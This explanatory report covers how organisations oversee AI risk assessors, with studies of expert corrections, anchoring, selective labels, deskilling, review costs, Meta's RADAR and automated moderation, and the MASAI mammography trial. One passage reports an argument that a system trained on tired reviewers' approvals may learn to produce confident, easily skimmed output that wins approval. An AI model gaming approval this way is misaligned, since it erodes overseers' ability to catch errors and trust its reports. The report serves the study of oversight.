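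Human experts should estimate some of the numbers themselves before they see the simulated ones. In a risk model with 50 estimates, they might take the eight that affect the total most or on which different AI models disagree most, plus two at random. It makes sense to compare quantities as ratios. If the experts' figures are regularly three times as high as the simulated ones, the other 40 estimates need another look too. Asking both the experts and the AI models a few questions with known answers would show whose ranges are too narrow.

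When estimates are far apart, the experts should first check whether everyone answered the same question, and then whether they had the same facts. If the gap remains, averaging is a poor way to close it. The average of 8,400 and 158,000 attacks a year is about 83,000, which is far from either panel's median. The organisation can instead run the risk model with each number. If both lead to the same decision, it can record the disagreement and leave it unresolved. If they don't, it is worth putting more expert time into that estimate or running an experiment.

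## What should happen to the experts' corrections?

When an expert overrides an AI assessor's rating, the organisation gets a corrected case and some information about where the assessor goes wrong. That information may be more useful than the correction, because an error is often one of many similar ones. In the Nokia Bell Labs study, GPT-4 would probably have repeated the same 21 errors the next day.

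### Four ways to use a correction

Suppose an AI assessor rates a warehouse program as low-risk because it looks like ordinary logistics software. An expert raises the rating after noticing that the program assigns tasks according to how fast each employee works, which makes it high-risk under the AI Act.

The organisation can correct only the case the expert reviewed. The correction takes effect at once, and if the expert is wrong, the damage is limited to one program. But similar programs that the assessor rated last month keep their low ratings, and the next one will probably get a low rating too.

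Rewriting the criteria or the assessor's instructions takes hours or days and affects every later rating. A sentence written for one case can also change the ratings of others. For example, "Software that assigns work to employees is high-risk" would also cover a simple rota that gives everyone shifts in turn. Good wording can make a big difference, as it did for the ransom question, but the effect is hard to predict. Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, watched 12 practitioners correct a language model's scores by giving it written feedback. One complained, "Same prompt, same everything, but now I have a different distribution".

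Moving a threshold changes which ratings an expert sees, but not the ratings themselves. The change can be made in a minute, but choosing the right value takes enough checked cases to know how often the assessor is wrong at each confidence level. A lower threshold also wouldn't have helped with the warehouse program if the assessor was confident in its mistake.

Retraining the model on corrected cases takes weeks and usually requires at least several hundred examples. It can fix errors that people can't put into words. But nobody can see directly what has changed in the model, ratings that were right may become wrong, and the model also learns the reviewers' mistakes. An organisation should therefore retrain only when clearer criteria and better case descriptions have failed. Many can't retrain because they rent their model from another company. Adding old cases to the model's instructions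 as examples has some of the same risks on a smaller scale.

### Criteria that shift during review

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Validates the Validators?* that rewriting criteria may never end. They asked nine practitioners to build automatic checks for a language model that picked well-known names out of tweets. The participants graded some of the model's answers as good or bad, and software called EvalGen looked for checks that matched their grades.

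People needed criteria to grade the answers, but they worked out their criteria by grading. The researchers call this criteria drift. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants, for example, started by failing any answer that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to pass an answer if most of its items were proper nouns. Some went back and changed earlier grades. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an answer they didn't think was bad, to be consistent with earlier grades.

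Adding a criterion for a problem that nobody had foreseen is clearly an improvement. The proper-noun change is more worrying, because the participants relaxed their standard to fit what the model produced. In a risk assessment, a reviewer who has read 50 fluent justifications for tracking employees may start to find the practice normal. The study was small and the task was trivial, and people who apply a written law have less room to change their standards, though the AI Act's terms also need interpretation. One safeguard is to ask an expert who hasn't seen the AI's answers whether the new wording is better. The organisation should then apply the new wording to old cases too, or two identical products may have different ratings depending on when they arrived.

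Newer tools are designed with the expectation that criteria will shift. *EvalAssist* (2025) lets people save test cases and try new wording on them before running it on a large batch. In Attune, built by Chopra and colleagues, a language model compares pairs of cases and gives reasons, which the software turns into a list of criteria that users can edit. The software then chooses the scores that contradict the fewest comparisons. If a user corrects a score, the correction becomes a fixed condition for later scoring. Users can also see which scores each change affected and build a set of cases they have graded themselves to measure progress.

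The researchers compared Attune with software that automatically rewrites a prompt, giving both the same feedback. With the same written rules, Attune rated severity correctly for 86% of 86 simulated accident victims, compared with 78% for the rewritten prompt. On 500 school essays, Attune was right 58% of the time and the rewritten prompt 41%. Individual corrections varied a lot in value. One corrected example for each of the six possible essay scores raised Attune's accuracy from 18% to 43%. For the accident victims, four corrected examples raised it only from 60% to 63%. That is a gain of two or three patients, and they may be mostly the ones whose ratings were corrected.

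Attune has two drawbacks for risk ratings. It scores cases relative to each other, which makes sense for patients competing for an ambulance, but a product's legal risk level shouldn't depend on which other products are being rated. A fixed correction also stays in force even if the expert was wrong. In a test with eight domain experts, each graded only three to eight cases as a benchmark, after seeing Attune's scores, and they rarely returned to the criteria after a first look. The sessions lasted an hour, so people may use the tool differently over months.

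### Sixty-one claims and nine specialists

Experts can also correct an AI's general claims before it handles any cases. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) tested this in *What Should an LLM Know?* on software configuration, which means finding good settings for a complex program when each trial is expensive. A language model wrote up to ten claims about each of eight tasks, such as which settings would raise costs. Nine specialists with 2 to 30 years of experience then reviewed 61 claims by email. They accepted 47 (77%), modified 8, rejected 1 and were unsure about 5. After follow-up questions, 56 rules remained, and the model used them to propose settings.

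With the reviewed rules, the model was in the statistically best group of methods on seven of the eight tasks. The same model without any rules was in that group on six. However, EZR, a simple search program with no language model, was also in the best group on seven tasks, in 0.04 seconds and at no cost. The model with the reviewed rules did slightly better than EZR, with a better median result on seven tasks and a tie on the eighth.

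We can't tell how much of this came from the review, because the researchers never ran the model with the same claims unreviewed. The closest comparison is a version in which the model wrote its own rules and followed them unchecked. That version was in the best group on five tasks, but it wrote new rules for every run, and a difference of two tasks out of eight could be luck. The 77% could reflect either accurate claims or agreeable reviewers, because the specialists saw the claims before forming a view and nobody had planted false ones.

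Two specialists reviewed the same claims about one task. Each accepted six, but the first modified two and the second was unsure about two. The model's median result was the same with either set of rules, so experts can disagree about the rules without changing the median result.

In the larger, fully automatic part of the study, the model's results were in the best group on 36 of 49 tasks, whether or not it was asked to write down rules before proposing settings. When it also had to check each proposal against the rules and revise it, that rose to 44. A model can state a rule correctly and then break it, so after rewriting a criterion, an organisation should have the AI assessor check each rating against the new wording in a separate step.

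### When corrections start from the AI's answer

Using the specialists' agreement with the claims as training data would be a problem. Suppose an AI assessor rates 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. Reviewers who can see its ratings correct 40 of these errors and change nothing else. The logged error rate is then 4%, although the true rate is 10%. An organisation using the 7.5% threshold from the cost example would stop sending such cases to experts when it should continue.

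The problem gets worse if the organisation uses the reviewed ratings as the answer key for testing a new model. The key contains 60 wrong answers, all copied from the old assessor. The old assessor therefore scores 96% (900 right answers plus the 60 shared errors) and a perfect new model scores 94%, so the organisation would keep the old assessor.

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, measured how much an AI's answer influences people's judgments. Participants saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether they were more sad or more happy on average. They then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. When the two differed, participants switched 33% of the time, compared with 11% when the answer came from another person. The AI was right 66% of the time, only slightly more often than people on their own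 (63%).

Anchoring does no harm when the AI is right. Overrides are still informative, because the reviewer had to go against the AI's suggestion. Agreement is much weaker evidence, so an organisation that wants to learn from its reviewers should use the ratings they recorded before seeing the AI's and give almost no weight to simple confirmations.

### When experts see only the escalated cases

Corrections can also mislead because they leave out cases that nobody reviewed. Suppose an assessor rates 100 of 1,000 products as high-risk and sends only these to experts, who confirm 80. The other 900 include 45 high-risk products that nobody checks. The log contains 80 high-risk products, all caught by the assessor, so the assessor's recall appears to be 100%. The true figure is 80 out of 125, or 64%. If experts never review a product category, such as toys, the log will contain no errors about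 it.

This is the selective labels problem. The standard example is bail, where a court can see whether released defendants commit crimes but not what detained ones would have done. Medical researchers have studied the problem for decades as verification bias, which arises when only some patients get the definitive test, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists further examples from child welfare, financial auditing and content moderation. A model retrained on such data estimates whether something is likely given that a human already thought so, rather than whether it is likely overall, as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains.

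That paper proposes that the model treat the experts' judgement as the missing answer where they always dismiss a certain kind of case. This fails if the experts are consistently wrong. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) instead uses the differences between reviewers. If cases are assigned more or less at random, the cases a strict reviewer escalates show what a lenient colleague lets through.

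Bail researchers need such methods because a court can't release dangerous people at random to learn what they would do. In product assessment, an expert can read any case, so the organisation can use a simpler method and audit a random sample. A 5% sample of the 900 low ratings is 45 cases and would contain two or three misses on average, each representing about 20 in the whole group. But the sample has about a one in ten chance of containing none, so the organisation should pool several months of audits before concluding that misses are rare.

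*Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes another problem, which an audit doesn't help with: decisions change the outcomes that people later use to judge them. Suppose 20 of 100 high-rated products would harm someone without safeguards, and the safeguards that follow a high rating prevent the harm in 15 cases. The incident records then show harm from only 5. A model retrained on these records would treat 95 of the high ratings as false alarms and rate similar products lower, so those products would lose the safeguards that had worked. An organisation can avoid this by recording which safeguards each product had and asking experts to judge what the risk would be without them.

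### When a model learns from judgements it influenced

Glickman and Sharot also showed how training can enlarge a small bias. Exactly half of their sets of faces were more sad than happy, but the first group of participants called 53% of all the sets sad. An image-recognition model trained on these answers classified 65% of new sets as sad.

The researchers traced the increase to inconsistency in the answers. When they trained the model on correct answers with a 3-point tilt towards "sad", it reproduced the tilt, but when they used random answers with the same tilt, it called every set sad. If a model can't find a real pattern, it is right most often when it always gives the more common answer.

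The same thing could happen with risk ratings that divide experts. Suppose experts would rate 55 of 100 similar products high-risk and 45 low-risk, and nothing in the descriptions explains the difference. A model trained on their ratings would rate all 100 high, with 55% confidence. Under the specimen protocol, a high rating goes to an expert if it has more than a 36% chance of being wrong, so experts would review all 100. If they can see the model's rating, and a third of the 45 who would have said "low" switch, as in the faces experiment, the number of high ratings rises to 70. After retraining, the model's confidence rises to 70% and its high ratings are accepted without review, so the experts' remaining disagreement no longer shows up in the process, although nobody has learned anything new about the products.

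Training only on the experts' blind ratings would have kept the split at 55 to 45. A large language model adjusted with a few hundred examples may also amplify biases less than a small image model does, or in different ways.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe a related danger in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. A system trained to win approval from tired reviewers may learn to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim. Further training would then make careful review even harder. They argue that this could happen but do not demonstrate it experimentally. The danger applies most directly to companies that train on users' approvals, but an organisation that only rewrites the system's instructions could create a weaker version of this feedback loop by keeping the wording that leads to the fewest overrides.

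### What the AI does to the reviewer's judgement

In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, the AI also influenced people. A new group of participants called 50% of the sets sad before they worked with the biased model. While working with it, they called 56% sad on average, and 61% in the last of six rounds. They gave these first answers before seeing the model's answer to the same set. Participants who saw other people's answers instead showed no significant change.

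In another task, participants estimated how many moving dots were going to the right. A biased program made their own estimates more biased, and an accurate one made them more accurate by about the same amount. But participants thought the accurate program had influenced them more. So reviewers may be wrong when they say that the AI doesn't affect them, even if they believe it.

The participants were online volunteers making snap judgements, not experts working from a file and a legal text. The researchers didn't test whether the effect lasts, and the dots task shows that working with a good AI can improve people's judgement. Still, the result weakens a safeguard that the specimen protocol relies on. An expert who rates a case without seeing the AI's answer may still be influenced by its answers on the previous 500 cases. At least some of the blind ratings should therefore come from experts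 who don't regularly work with the assessor.

### Do skills fade?

Reviewers who depend on an AI might also lose the skill to work without it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Four centres in Poland introduced an AI that points out growths during colonoscopies. The researchers looked at 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced doctors performed without the AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the examinations before the introduction and 22.4% after.

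Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and suspects that over-reliance on AI was part of the cause, according to Fortune (2025). But the study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so different patients or the time of year could also explain the drop. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also advises against blaming the AI alone.

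A larger Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
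| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than before. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the AI in other examinations when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary.

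The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a loss either. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, which would be almost as large as the fall in Poland. Some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. There is also some evidence that AI can help people learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report better quality measures among doctors who had trained with AI, although the study included only six doctors.

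Mitchell and colleagues take a much firmer view, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get for the rare moments when it fails. Their main concern is AI agents, which carry out long series of actions while a user approves the steps. They cite research on automation, reports by programmers who find it hard to stay attentive, and early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model.

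Mitchell and colleagues' argument is weaker for AI assessors than for agents. To the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, they reply that judging a document is much easier than keeping track of an agent's plan while the agent carries it out. That is a fair reply for agents, but checking a risk rating is closer to judging a document. Their argument is strongest for new staff, who may never learn to assess a case from scratch.

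Their remedies take little enough effort to be worth adopting while the evidence is unsettled. They include regular practice without AI, rotating people between tasks, and separating reviewers from anyone who benefits from an approval. They also suggest watching for reviews that get faster while the approval rate stays the same. They warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start trying to improve the measure instead of the review. In risk assessment, blind audit cases can provide the regular practice, since experts must assess them without help.

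### A loop that avoids these faults

Nirujan and colleagues found that existing safeguards tend to cover separate parts of the process. The tools they reviewed detect problems, keep records or block updates, but rarely connect these functions with the people responsible. The following loop makes that connection for an AI assessor.

1. **Log the reason.** For each override, the expert fills in the specimen protocol's log, including the fact or legal clause that decided it. "Disagree" is not enough to act on.

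2. **Sort the causes.** Once a month, someone groups the overrides and the errors from the audit sample. The cause determines the response:

| Cause | Response |
|---|---|
| The description left out a fact | Add a question to the submission form |
| The assessor misread a clear rule | Add an example, or a separate check against that rule |
| The rule is ambiguous | Rewrite it and apply it to old cases |
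| The assessor is unreliable on a subject | Send that subject to experts, and retrain only if this takes too much of their time |
| The expert was wrong | Restore the rating and leave the assessor alone |
| Experts disagree because their values differ | Keep both views and let the decision-maker choose |

3. **Change one thing.** If the team rewrites a rule and switches models in the same week, nobody will know which of the two caused an improvement or a new error.

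4. **Retest on a blind set.** Experts label a set of cases blind, and the team never uses these cases for training or as examples. The team should compare the old and new versions case by case. If a new instruction fixes 12 of 300 ratings and breaks 5, luck alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in seven. New misses deserve a closer look even if the total improves. The set also wears out, because a team that studies its errors starts to write instructions for those particular cases, so part of it needs replacing regularly.

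5. **Record the version.** The record should include the model, the instructions, the criteria, the thresholds and the test result. The organisation can then restore an earlier version and find every case that a faulty one rated.

6. **Repeat after every model update, and on a schedule.** Drift in the cases can make an assessor worse even if nobody changes the model, a problem known as "judge drift" in *PromptOps* (2026). Recent cases in the blind set make this visible.

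7. **Report outcomes back to reviewers.** Experts should learn which of their overrides held up, which errors they missed and what happened to products they cleared. It is better to report these in batches than one at a time, since the weaker judges in the bail study overreacted to a single shocking case. The report should also include results from the audit sample. Otherwise reviewers would hear mostly about cases that someone had already found suspicious.

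## How much time does expert review cost, and what does it buy?

Experts spend time on audits, blind ratings and logging their reasons, in addition to reviewing the cases that the intervention rule sends them. Whether another hour of review is worthwhile depends on how many more misses it would catch and how much longer everyone else in the queue would wait.

### The trade-off curve

A random 10% of cases contains about 10% of the AI assessor's errors, but if software ranks the cases by risk, the riskiest 10% can contain far more. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that scores every change to Meta's software. Flagging the riskiest 10% catches 60% of the changes that cause a serious incident.

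Suppose an office gets 1,000 cases a week, its AI assessor rates 50 of them too low, and its ranking of doubtful cases is as good as Meta's. Each review costs €50, and experts correct 80% of the misses they read. For other review rates, the table is based on the assumption that the share of misses reaching an expert equals the share of cases reviewed, raised to the power 0.22. This formula matches Meta's figure, since reviewing 10% of cases would send about 60% of the misses to an expert (0.1^0.22 ≈ 0.6).

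| Cases reviewed | Cost per week | Misses left, most doubtful cases first | Misses left, random cases | Cost of each further miss caught, most doubtful first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | €0 | 50 | 50 | – |
| 5% | €2,500 | 29 | 48 | €120 |
| 10% | €5,000 | 26 | 46 | €730 |
| 20% | €10,000 | 22 | 42 | €1,250 |
| 50% | €25,000 | 16 | 30 | €2,400 |
| 100% | €50,000 | 10 | 10 | €4,400 |

Reviewers catch 21 misses in the first 50 reviews but only 12 in the last 800. More reviews are worthwhile until catching the next miss would cost more than the miss itself. If a miss costs €2,000, that means reviewing about 26% of cases, while at €20,000 reviewing every case is worthwhile.

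The curve depends on how the cases are ranked for review. If an assessor is highly confident in its misses, they are ranked last, and the results are closer to those from reviewing random cases. The table also leaves out correct ratings that reviewers change to wrong ones, which would worsen the results in the rows with the most review.

### Why 23% can take so much longer than 20%

The table doesn't account for delay. If the office has six experts who each need an hour per case, they can review 240 cases in a 40-hour week. They couldn't keep up if 26% of cases were sent for review, and even 23% would cause delays.

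To estimate the wait, treat the six experts as one reviewer who finishes a case every ten minutes. The load is the number of cases they receive divided by the number they can do. If cases arrive at random and some take longer than others, the average wait before a review starts is roughly

load / (1 − load)

times the ten minutes. At 20%, the load is 200/240, or 83%, and the waiting factor is 5, which means 50 minutes. At 23%, the load is 96% and the factor is 23, or nearly four hours. So 15% more reviews make the wait more than four times as long. At 24% the experts have no slack at all, and the queue grows without limit.

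Most offices could tolerate a four-hour wait, but a team this busy is also slow to clear a backlog, which is a bigger problem. At 20%, the experts have time for 40 extra cases a week and can clear a backlog of 100 in two and a half weeks. At 23%, they have time for only 10, so the same backlog takes ten weeks. If one of the six takes a two-week holiday, 60 cases pile up, and the team needs six weeks to catch up.

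The share of cases an office sends to experts can rise from 20% to 23% without anyone intending it, for example because a new version of the model is slightly less confident. A threshold that leaves the experts some spare time is therefore safer, even if the cost rule alone would send them more cases.

According to Adams and colleagues, the average amount of code in a change written by a person at Meta rose by 105.9% in a year, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, mostly because of AI agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

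### What happens when reviewers hurry

A team can shorten its queue by working faster. If the six experts spend 48 minutes on each case instead of 60, they can review 300 a week. With 23% of cases sent to them, the average wait falls from nearly four hours to less than half an hour.

When experts hurry, the shorter queue is easy to see, but the additional misses they leave uncorrected are not. Suppose hurrying lowers the share of misses they correct, among the cases they read, from 80% to 70%. If they read 230 cases containing about 36 misses, they correct 25. Without hurrying, the same team would have read only 200 cases but corrected 28 misses.

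Experts in a hurry are likely to skip the steps that don't show up in the finished review, such as opening the original records or asking the product team a question. They then have only the AI assessor's summary, without the kind of extra information that probably helped the hotline workers in Allegheny County resist wrong scores.

The best-known figures on review speed come from software. Cortex's *A practical guide to risk-based code review* describes a study of 2,500 reviews at Cisco, in which reviewers found far fewer defects once they read more than 200 to 400 lines in one sitting or more than about 500 lines an hour. The exact limits deserve some caution because the study predates AI-written code and Cortex is a vendor summarising another vendor's work. An organisation can find its own limits by planting errors and comparing how many its reviewers catch in quiet and busy weeks.

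### Saving time without hurrying

Software can also shorten a review by finding the relevant passages. *Optimising Human-Machine Collaboration for Efficient High-Precision Information Extraction from Text Documents* (Butcher, Zilka and colleagues, 2023) cites a project in which a forensic psychologist spent over 600 hours marking up 24 online chats by hand, about 25 hours per chat. The researchers' own tool suggests answers to set questions about a document and shows the passages behind them, and a person accepts or rejects each suggestion. On criminal justice documents, its answers were about as precise as manual work and took far less time. But the researchers rate this approach lower on recall, because people can't confirm a fact if the software never shows them the passage. This is a serious weakness in risk assessment, because the missing passage may be the one that makes a product high-risk.

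Some delays come from how reviews are assigned rather than from the reading itself. Engineers at Meta often asked a whole team to review a code change, so no one person felt responsible. In a 2023 experiment with 12,500 code authors, Rigby and colleagues had software name one reviewer instead, and review time fell substantially. This requires almost no extra resources, and any office with a shared inbox could try it.

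The largest time savings are in expert elicitation. A simulated Delphi panel takes minutes, while a human one can take weeks. So far, though, the simulated estimates are only good enough for limited uses such as drafting.

### Half a million code changes at Meta

Meta uses RADAR, a system that approves some code changes without a human reviewer, to reduce its backlog. Fixed rules first exclude sensitive areas, such as code relevant to financial reporting. The risk model must then rank the change among the safest, and a language model that checks the code must give a confidence score of at least 8 out of 10 that it contains only safe kinds of edit, such as removing unused code. A change that fails any check goes to a human reviewer.

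The threshold for the risk score depends on who wrote the change. By default, a change written by a person qualifies only if it is among the safest 5%. For some automated sources with a good safety record, a change qualifies if it is in the safest half. These sources must have caused no serious incident in the past 60 days, and Meta limits how many changes from each can go through per day.

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and released 331,720 of them. During this period, Meta raised a threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile, so the safest half of changes could qualify instead of the safest quarter. The approval rate then reached 60.31%, but Adams and colleagues don't report the earlier rate, so we can't tell how much the higher threshold increased it. They conclude that the higher threshold did not make releases less safe, but their safety figures combine changes from before and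 after the move, which could hide a decline in safety.

The median review time for changes was 35% lower with RADAR than with human reviewers. Adams and colleagues also report that the time to close a change fell by "over 330%", which can't be literal because a time can't fall by more than 100%. Engineers later undid RADAR-reviewed changes at a third of the rate of other changes, and serious incidents were a fiftieth as common.

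These comparisons overstate RADAR's safety, because RADAR gets the easy changes. The risk model's figures show how large this effect can be. If the riskiest 10% of changes cause 60% of the incidents, the other 90% cause 40%. A change in the safer group is then about 13 times less likely to cause an incident than one in the riskier group, even if nobody reviews either. RADAR selects much more strictly than that, so selection alone could explain most or all of the factor of 50.

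A fair test would randomly assign half of the changes that qualify for RADAR to human reviewers. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they had no random assignment, but they offer one better piece of evidence in a footnote. Experts examined all the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them, although these experts worked at the company and were judging in hindsight.

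Vercel's *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* reports that the software company let 671 low-risk changes skip review and had to undo none of them. The true rate of undone changes is therefore probably below 0.6%, but that rate doesn't include errors nobody noticed.

Total harm can also rise when the error rate is low. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*, which summarises a Reuters investigation, reports that code changes to Meta's internal platforms and infrastructure rose by 220% in a year, while major technical and security incidents rose by 40% and the time spent dealing with them by 70%. If the counts of changes and incidents cover roughly the same systems, incidents per change fell by more than half even though total incidents rose. These figures don't show that RADAR caused the increase in incidents, but an organisation that uses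 AI to handle more cases should track the number of misses as well as the rate.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest test of using AI to set how many experts read a case is the Swedish MASAI trial of breast cancer screening. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is the standard procedure. In the other group, an AI assessment of each mammogram was used to choose whether one or two radiologists should read it. The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the control group.

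The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screenings or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report these final results:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
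| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. That means about 1.1 readings per woman instead of two.

The researchers had set out to show that interval cancers would be no more than 20% more common with AI. The result narrowly met that limit, with a plausible range from 35% fewer to 18% more. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. That is the best estimate, but it reflects a difference of about 11 women and could easily be chance. The gain in sensitivity is better supported (p = 0.031).

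MASAI avoids RADAR's problem because it assigned women to groups at random. Its main outcome also doesn't depend on the radiologists' opinion, since a cancer they overlook tends to show up later. The trial can't separate the benefit of sending cases to one or two readers from the benefit of the AI's help in reading them.

At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial supports dropping the second expert in most cases but did not test dropping the only one. Few companies have two experts review each product.

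### Meta's product risk reviews

Meta has gone further with the reviews it does before launching new features. In *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, Allyn and Bond (2025) reported for the American broadcaster NPR on internal documents that described plans to automate up to 90% of these risk assessments. Previously, human assessors had to approve a feature before it could reach billions of users. Under the new process, the product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an instant decision listing the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default.

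Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing them, and that human experts would still handle "novel and complex issues". Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, also saw a case for more AI, because people can only do so much in a given time. But she wanted humans to check the systems.

The documents showed that Meta was considering automation in areas that are hard to call low-risk, including AI safety, risks to young people and violent content. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, said that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that Meta judges them partly on how quickly they launch products. Krieger also said that some past self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. A former executive feared that less scrutiny would let more harmful changes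 through. Users in the European Union may notice less difference, because Meta's headquarters in Ireland was to keep making decisions about products for the EU.

Krieger's point about incentives seems the most serious, because product teams supply the answers and also have a say in whether a human reviews them. A team that wants to launch soon has little reason to ask for a manual review. The audits could show how often this goes wrong if Meta chooses the cases at random and its auditors don't rely on the questionnaire.

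In October 2025, Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its privacy and risk teams, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. In a memo, Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, gave the move from manual to automated reviews as a reason. In March 2026, Protti wrote in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that AI usually does a first pass while experts check its accuracy and focus on new and important cases. Meta wants manual work to be "the fallback — not the default".

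Protti claims that reviews have become faster and more accurate, but the article contains no error rates or audit results. It doesn't give the share of decisions that Meta has automated, so it's unclear whether the company reached 90%. It also doesn't specify whether experts check every first pass or only some.

It does give the number of reviews, which is tens of thousands a year. If each of 30,000 reviews took an expert an hour, 18 full-time experts could do them all. At ten hours each, the reviews would take about 180 experts, in a company with around 75,000 employees. Meta can clearly afford this, so the better argument for automation is probably speed. But much of the delay may come from queues, forms and missing information, which Meta could reduce while still having an expert decide.

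### The dispute over Meta's content moderation

No company could have experts read everything that billions of people post. Meta has used AI alongside human moderators for years. In March, Meta (2026) announced more advanced AI systems for finding scams and other serious violations, and Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that Meta would rely less on outside firms.

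Language models had replaced about half of Meta's requests for human moderation by June, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Meta planned to raise that share to more than 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* states that people still set the policies, test the models and make the final decision when someone appeals against losing an account.

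In November 2026, Meta employees told the Guardian that the change was going badly. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the newspaper's description of "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Employees said that the AI handles nuance poorly, especially outside English, and removes legitimate posts. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that one employee told the newspaper it had become much harder to reach anyone who could fix a mistake.

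Critics also cite a count by the group Repro Uncensored, which recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). That is about six times the earlier rate. But the figures don't show how many takedowns were wrong, and a group will hear about more takedowns as it becomes better known.

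Meta denies any political bias. It says that in its latest tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more actual violations. It also says users can appeal.

Meta's average and its employees' complaints could both be accurate. Suppose human moderators are wrong in 10% of cases in every language, while the AI is wrong in 7.5% of English cases and 13.5% of cases in other languages. If four-fifths of the cases are in English, the AI is wrong in 8.7% of cases overall, so it makes 13% fewer mistakes than the humans did. But users who write in other languages would face 35% more mistakes than before.

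An average error rate also doesn't reflect how long mistakes last. A wrong takedown that a moderator reverses the next day does much less harm than one that nobody reviews for months. If Meta has cut the staff who handle difficult appeals, users could be worse off even though the AI makes fewer mistakes.

Meta's moderation models learned partly from human decisions on past appeals, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. With fewer moderators, Meta will have fewer new human decisions to train the models on or to check whether they have got worse. Meta could settle much of the dispute by publishing how long appeals take and the results of blind audits of random posts, with separate figures for wrongful removals and missed violations in each language.
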